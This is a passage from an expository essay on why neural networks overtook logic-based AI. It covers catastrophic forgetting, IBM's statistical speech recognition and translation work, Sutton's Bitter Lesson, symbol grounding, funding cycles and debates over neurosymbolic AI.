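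Training a neural network on one new fact can damage what it has already learned. Take the trained "or" unit, with weights of 6 and 6 and a bias of −3, and suppose the input 1, 0 should now give 0. Training on that example alone lowers w₁ and the bias by equal amounts. When each has fallen by 3, the output for 1, 0 is 0.05. But the output for 0, 1, which should still be 1, has dropped from 0.95 to 0.5 because it depends on the same bias.

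In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in a larger network. They taught it to add one to other numbers and then to add two. It began to lose the first skill almost as soon as it started learning the second. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the forgetting, but it requires storing the old examples and doing extra training.

Large language models still do most of their learning before release. Developers generally keep a released model's weights fixed while people use it, and release a new version to add knowledge or abilities. The model can get current information from the user's message, a web search or notes saved from earlier sessions. It can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in the message, as OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020.

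This is more like McCarthy's advice taker than like training. It counts as learning by Simon's definition if the model then does better, but the improvement lasts only as long as the text is available. Giving the model a fact also doesn't guarantee that it will use the fact properly. GPT-5.1, for example, failed to withdraw defeated conclusions.

Tran and colleagues consider the ability to adapt to novelty the best measure of general intelligence, and they criticize language models for handling exceptions badly. Vityaev and Mantsivoda's criticism therefore applies to current neural networks too, at least if they mean that a system should keep improving its general knowledge from feedback while in use. That criticism can't explain why neural networks overtook logic-based AI, because the networks that did so, including the ImageNet competition winners, had stopped learning before they were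 tested.

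## Other explanations: computation, data, perception and institutions

Neural networks had graded values and could learn from examples by 1958, and backpropagation was available by 1986, yet networks did not dominate AI until after the ImageNet competition of 2012. An explanation of logic-based AI's decline therefore has to include what changed in between.

The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 was a much larger relative of a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. Computation and data had changed far more than the design. If the computation a given sum can buy doubles every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012, so a training run that took six days in 2012 would have taken around 130 years on equally expensive computers in 1986. The data was also recent. ImageNet's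 builders collected photographs from the web and paid people online to label them.

### Statistics displaced hand-written rules first

Statistical models replaced hand-written rules in speech recognition and machine translation years before neural networks became dominant. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that IBM started a speech group in 1972 because it worried that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed. The company expected speech recognition to use much more. Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer.

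His group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a sound A, the recognizer looked for the words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W at all, and the group called its estimate of P(W) the language model. "I want to go" and "I want two go" sound alike, but the language model gives the first a higher probability.

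The group estimated each word's probability from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in a large collection of text. Many ordinary sequences never occur in such a collection, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words. Suppose that a sequence is new, that its last word follows the word before it 2 percent of the time, and that this last word makes up 0.1 percent of the text. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability is

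0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

By 1984 the group's system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in nearly real time, if the speaker paused between words and had trained the system on their own voice.

The group's members were "sure" that a grammar would predict words better than counting did, and one of the linguists on loan to them promised to write "a little grammar", but never did. The group also hoped that using parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, would improve the predictions, but found that it didn't. In 1987 the group paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many sentences, so that a program could learn the grammar from examples.

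From 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, ran a competing project. Jelinek considered Dragon, by the Carnegie Mellon graduate students Jim and Janet Baker, "clearly the best" of its recognizers. Dragon used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and attach probabilities to the states and sounds. The other teams used stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, though, and he gives no error rates. Harpy was the system that met ARPA's targets in 1976. Jelinek classes it with the template and rule-based systems, although it borrowed Dragon's idea of putting all the program's knowledge into a single network of states. Statistical methods became dominant only over the following decade.

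In 1987 Jelinek's group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. Their training data came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French and yielded about three million pairs of sentences. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment that started by treating 9,000 French words as equally likely translations of every English word. After training, the program's preferred translation of "hear" was "bravo", with a probability of 0.99, though a lexicographer would probably not have listed it first. English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!", and the program had learned that two "hears" usually correspond to one "bravo".

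In another experiment, the program translated 73 new sentences from French, using an English vocabulary of 1,000 words.

| Result | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Identical to the official English version | 4 |
| Same meaning in different words | 18 |
| Legitimate translation with a different meaning from the official version | 13 |
| Good English but not a translation | 11 |
| Ungrammatical | 27 |

Brown and colleagues counted the translations in the top three rows, 48 percent of the total, as reasonable. Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the official translations from scratch. The researchers did not test a rule-based program on the same sentences. In US government tests in 1992 and 1993, judges found IBM's later system, Candide, more fluent than the rule-based program Systran but less accurate. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system in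 2007 and began replacing that system with neural networks in 2016.

A history that goes straight from logic to neural networks therefore leaves out statistical models such as IBM's. The IBM models had no hidden units and did not create their own features. They worked with words from a fixed list, and anyone could read their tables of probabilities. But they learned and represented degrees of belief, so their success supports the claims that learning and uncertainty mattered. Eugene Charniak, a computational linguist who turned to statistics in 1992, called the belief that his field rested on logic a "false track" (Brown University, 2011).

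Symbolic programs such as ID3 could also learn, but usually from a few hundred or a few thousand examples that specialists had prepared. The Canadian parliament's translators had produced millions of examples through their ordinary work. Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but researchers dropped the idea because of theoretical objections. Brown and colleagues thought the true obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950.

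### Sutton and the price of computation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from reward, made this into a general explanation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same sequence of events in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that can use more computation as it gets cheaper. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving with more computation.

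Sutton contrasts computation with human knowledge, not logic with neural networks. His chess example is the 1997 defeat of Kasparov by Deep Blue, a symbolic program, and he notes that learning played no big part in it. Deep Blue won mainly by searching many moves ahead, so Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a 2025 article from *Nature*, is misleading when it describes the winning chess programs as "simply fed lots of game data." Deep Blue's designers had also chosen thousands of features for judging positions, so the win relied partly on human knowledge.

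Faster computers help search, which logic-based AI relies on, but how much they help depends on the problem. A program that tries every combination of truth values can handle only 13 more variables on a computer 8,000 times faster, because each variable doubles the work. A good chess program needs to examine about six continuations at each turn, so the same speedup lets it search about five turns further ahead. This makes it a much better player, because searching a little further usually improves its choice of move, whereas a theorem prover benefits only if the extra search finds a proof.

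Japan's Fifth Generation project came close to testing whether more computing power would help logic-based AI. Starting in 1982, it spent about ten years and $400 million on logic programming and built parallel computers with hundreds of processors to run logic programs. The computers worked, but the programs still could not handle speech, pictures and ordinary language as well as the project had intended.

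The argument from computation also depends on prices. Developers can improve a program with people's time or with computer time. In 1980 computer time was so expensive that it made more sense to pay people, and hand-written programs were often the best available. The balance shifted as computers became cheaper. The shift hurt hand-written systems more because the everyday world seems to have an endless supply of rare cases. If halving a program's errors always takes ten times as much effort, halving them three times takes 1,000 times as much. If the price of computation halves every two years, developers can afford about 1,000 times as much of it after 20 years, but no project can hire 1,000 times as many people.

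People wrote Cyc's statements by hand, whereas Brown and colleagues' translation program estimated 17 million probabilities from text. Each probability is much less useful than a well-chosen fact, but it takes almost no effort to obtain.

The computation explanation mostly accounts for the lack of learning rather than replacing it as a cause. Learning is how a program turns computation into knowledge. A faster computer would let Cyc answer sooner but would not add to its knowledge. When computation was expensive, the ability to learn was less useful, so McCarthy and Lenat had some reason to postpone it. The price of computation helps explain why symbolic AI's lack of learning, which had always been a weakness, became decisive only when it did.

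More computing power was not enough without a suitable method. Decision trees became faster to train, but people still had to supply useful features. Many neural designs of the 1980s did not improve much with scale. The neural designs that succeeded combined many layers, backpropagation and large amounts of natural data.

People kept supplying knowledge after 2012, but in a different form. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that convolutional networks are themselves a product of human ingenuity. Sutton had already conceded that modern vision systems build in convolution and certain invariances, but he considered these very little compared with the hand-designed features they replaced. They disagree partly about what counts as knowledge. In a 2021 column, *Looking back, looking ahead*, Goel observes that one side can see no prior knowledge in an image network,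 while the other sees it in the network's design. Goel thinks the real division is between relying on knowledge and relying on data, and that the names "symbolic" and "connectionist" obscure this.

In all four of Sutton's cases, too, methods that relied on computation succeeded. His lesson applies best where knowledge is hard to state and examples are plentiful, and neither was true of the new circuit boards XCON had to handle.

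### Perception and grounding

Another group of critics thought that symbolic AI had failed because its symbols had no connection to the world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday understanding depends on having a body, on skills, and on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody could reduce it to a collection of facts. One of his examples was the chair, which makes sense to creatures who get tired and whose knees bend the right way for sitting, in a culture with tables and desks. Someone who tried to list all this would need further facts to explain each item and to determine when it was relevant.

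At MIT in the 1980s, Brooks turned a related criticism into a way of building robots. He connected a robot's sensors to its motors through simple layers of control, rather than giving it a detailed internal description of its surroundings and having it reason about what to do. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it toward distant places. A robot called Herbert used this approach to find and collect soda cans in the laboratory's offices. Brooks argued that evolution had taken far longer to produce creatures that could see and move around than to get from those creatures to human reasoning, so seeing and moving were probably the hard part. Researchers who gave a program a list of symbols for the objects in a room had already done the seeing for it.

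The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone with no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to other characters, so the person never learns what any of them mean. A logic program is in a similar position. McCarthy's advice taker would make the same deductions about the airport trip if "desk" meant "canoe". Harnad proposed using neural networks to connect basic names to what the senses detect, then building other symbols from those names. A system that could recognize horses and stripes could then learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

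Language models trained only on text are a difficult case for these arguments. Such a model has been trained on far more text than Harnad's learner has seen, but it has had no more contact with the things the words stand for. It can still explain why somebody with stiff knees might struggle to get out of a low chair, so a program evidently doesn't need a body to use many everyday words well. Some current models also train on pictures and sound, but models trained only on text could already discuss chairs.

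Critics can reply in two ways. Harnad's argument was about whether a program's symbols mean anything to the program, and good answers don't settle that. The models also learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired the results of human experience secondhand. In a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence adds that written text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers share (AAAI, 2025). According to the report's chapter on robots and other embodied systems, a program can get this common sense only by interacting with the world. That is too strong, since language models answer many questions that require it. The chapter is more convincing in its claim that a program can't learn how to act just by reading or watching videos. The association also accepts there that a body is not strictly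 necessary for learning about cause and effect.

The argument correctly explains the decline in vision and speech, where symbolic programs depended on people to turn the world into symbols. It explains the decline in language less well. If symbols without senses were the main obstacle there, networks trained on text should have failed too. Language models better fit another part of Dreyfus's argument, that nobody could write down everyday know-how as rules, because they acquired much of it without anyone writing those rules.

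### Funding and rivalry

On the institutional account, symbolic AI rose and fell because of funding and competition between groups of researchers. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill approved of work on practical automation and of using computers to study the nervous system, but he thought the attempt to connect the two, mainly by building robots and general problem-solving programs, had been disappointing. He blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. The council then cut its support for AI to a few universities. Michie, whose group in Edinburgh was building robots, and McCarthy defended the field against Lighthill in a televised debate.

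Funding returned in the early 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted Britain and the United States to start large programs of their own, and companies invested in expert systems. Later in the decade, the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, many companies found their expert systems expensive to maintain, and funding fell again.

These cycles explain why AI grew and shrank, but not why networks overtook logic. Lighthill's report did not help neural networks, which had been short of money since Minsky and Papert criticized perceptrons in 1969. Symbolic AI also recovered from the cuts and had its greatest commercial success in the following decade.

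Rivalry between the camps is a better candidate. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write that the symbolic side long "mocked and ostracized" researchers who worked on neural networks. To trace each camp's influence, they collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI and compared how many from each were cited over time. They also mapped the 100 authors most cited in publications that mention AI. An algorithm that groups authors who are often cited together divided these 100 into two clusters.

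The count depends on the search terms used to sort the publications. The terms for symbolic AI include "expert system", "Prolog" and "minimax", but not "satisfiability" or "model checking", so the count could miss much of the work on verification, where logic did best. Neither side's list includes hidden Markov models, the methods that displaced rules in speech recognition.

Statistical researchers met hostility too. In *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney (2012) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 remark that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion, and says most experts in AI and language processing agreed. When Jelinek's group submitted its first translation results to the COLING conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science." The proceedings nevertheless contain a paper by the group, *A Statistical Approach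 to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988). IBM funded the work, so the group could have continued without the reviewers' approval.

Once neural networks began to succeed, their advocates were just as dismissive. In a 2015 article quoted in Noema, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for new paradigms to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions" with operations on large vectors (lists of numbers). Goel complains that each camp attacks caricatures of the other and that much of the recent argument repeats what he heard as a student in the 1980s.

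Institutions probably had their greatest effect through data. In 1987 Jelinek visited the US Defense Department's research agency to explain why the country needed a large shared collection of text. The visit led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which has supplied language researchers with data ever since. ImageNet also needed organizers and funding. More support for neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s might have produced such collections some years earlier, but it could not have made the computers of 1986 thousands of times faster. Reviewers' hostility also can't explain the result of the 2012 competition, because every entry was scored on the same photographs.

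### What researchers think now

Many AI researchers don't regard the outcome as final. AAAI surveyed its community for the 2025 report and received 475 responses, about two thirds from people based mainly at universities. Just over 55 percent of respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning. One question was what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning.

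| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents, % |
|---|---|
| 25 percent or less | 38.2 |
| At least 50 percent | 61.8 |
| At least 75 percent (included in the row above) | 24.8 |

Scientific American reports this as most members saying that AI will need "a heavy dose" of symbolic methods. That majority was only about 160 people who chose to respond, most of whom worked on the subject they were asked about. It is also unclear what they were estimating. AlphaGeometry, for example, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, and the percentage of it that is symbolic depends on whether one counts code, computing time or solved problems.

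Few of these respondents equate reasoning with proof, though AI researchers have been accused of mistaking logical inference for reasoning. Only 23.7 percent thought a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4 percent thought it must guarantee correct results. Researchers in the 1960s may have held a different view.

In the same survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. These opinions soon became dated, because the survey was over by March 2025, months before language models did well at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a proof checker and well over a year before they produced the major proofs of October 2026.

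The main alternative to pure scaling is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic representation or inference. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has advocated it for years. In a 2020 lecture, Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, classified such systems by how their neural and symbolic parts are combined. In AlphaGo, for example, a symbolic search uses a neural network to evaluate positions. In other designs, a neural network calls a symbolic program or has logical rules built into its structure.

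One argument for combining neural networks with symbolic programs is that symbols reduce the need for data. Jiayuan Mao, who works on robot learning, told Scientific American about a system in which a network recognizes the objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are related. A network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. The combined system needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92 percent with a hundredth. The questions concerned simple objects, such as rubber balls and glass cubes, for which people can easily supply the right concepts.

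In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (March 2026), Belle and Marcus call this approach the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They reject the view that scaling is enough and point to large models' persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. Language models' failures to withdraw defeated conclusions support their view. The mathematical results of October 2026 are harder to credit to one side. Language models found the proofs, which favors scaling, but a symbolic program checked them, and some researchers would call any such combination neurosymbolic. A model that writes and runs a short Python program to do a calculation could qualify too. If the term covers this much, its advocates are almost certain to be proved right, but that would be little evidence for the older hope of building intelligence from hand-written logic.

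Other researchers reject neurosymbolic AI or don't care about the label. LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, will use anything that improves her robots, but thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea. Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." He objects to the manual crafting, so his criticism would not apply to the systems Mao hopes for, which would invent their own symbols and ways of reasoning with them.
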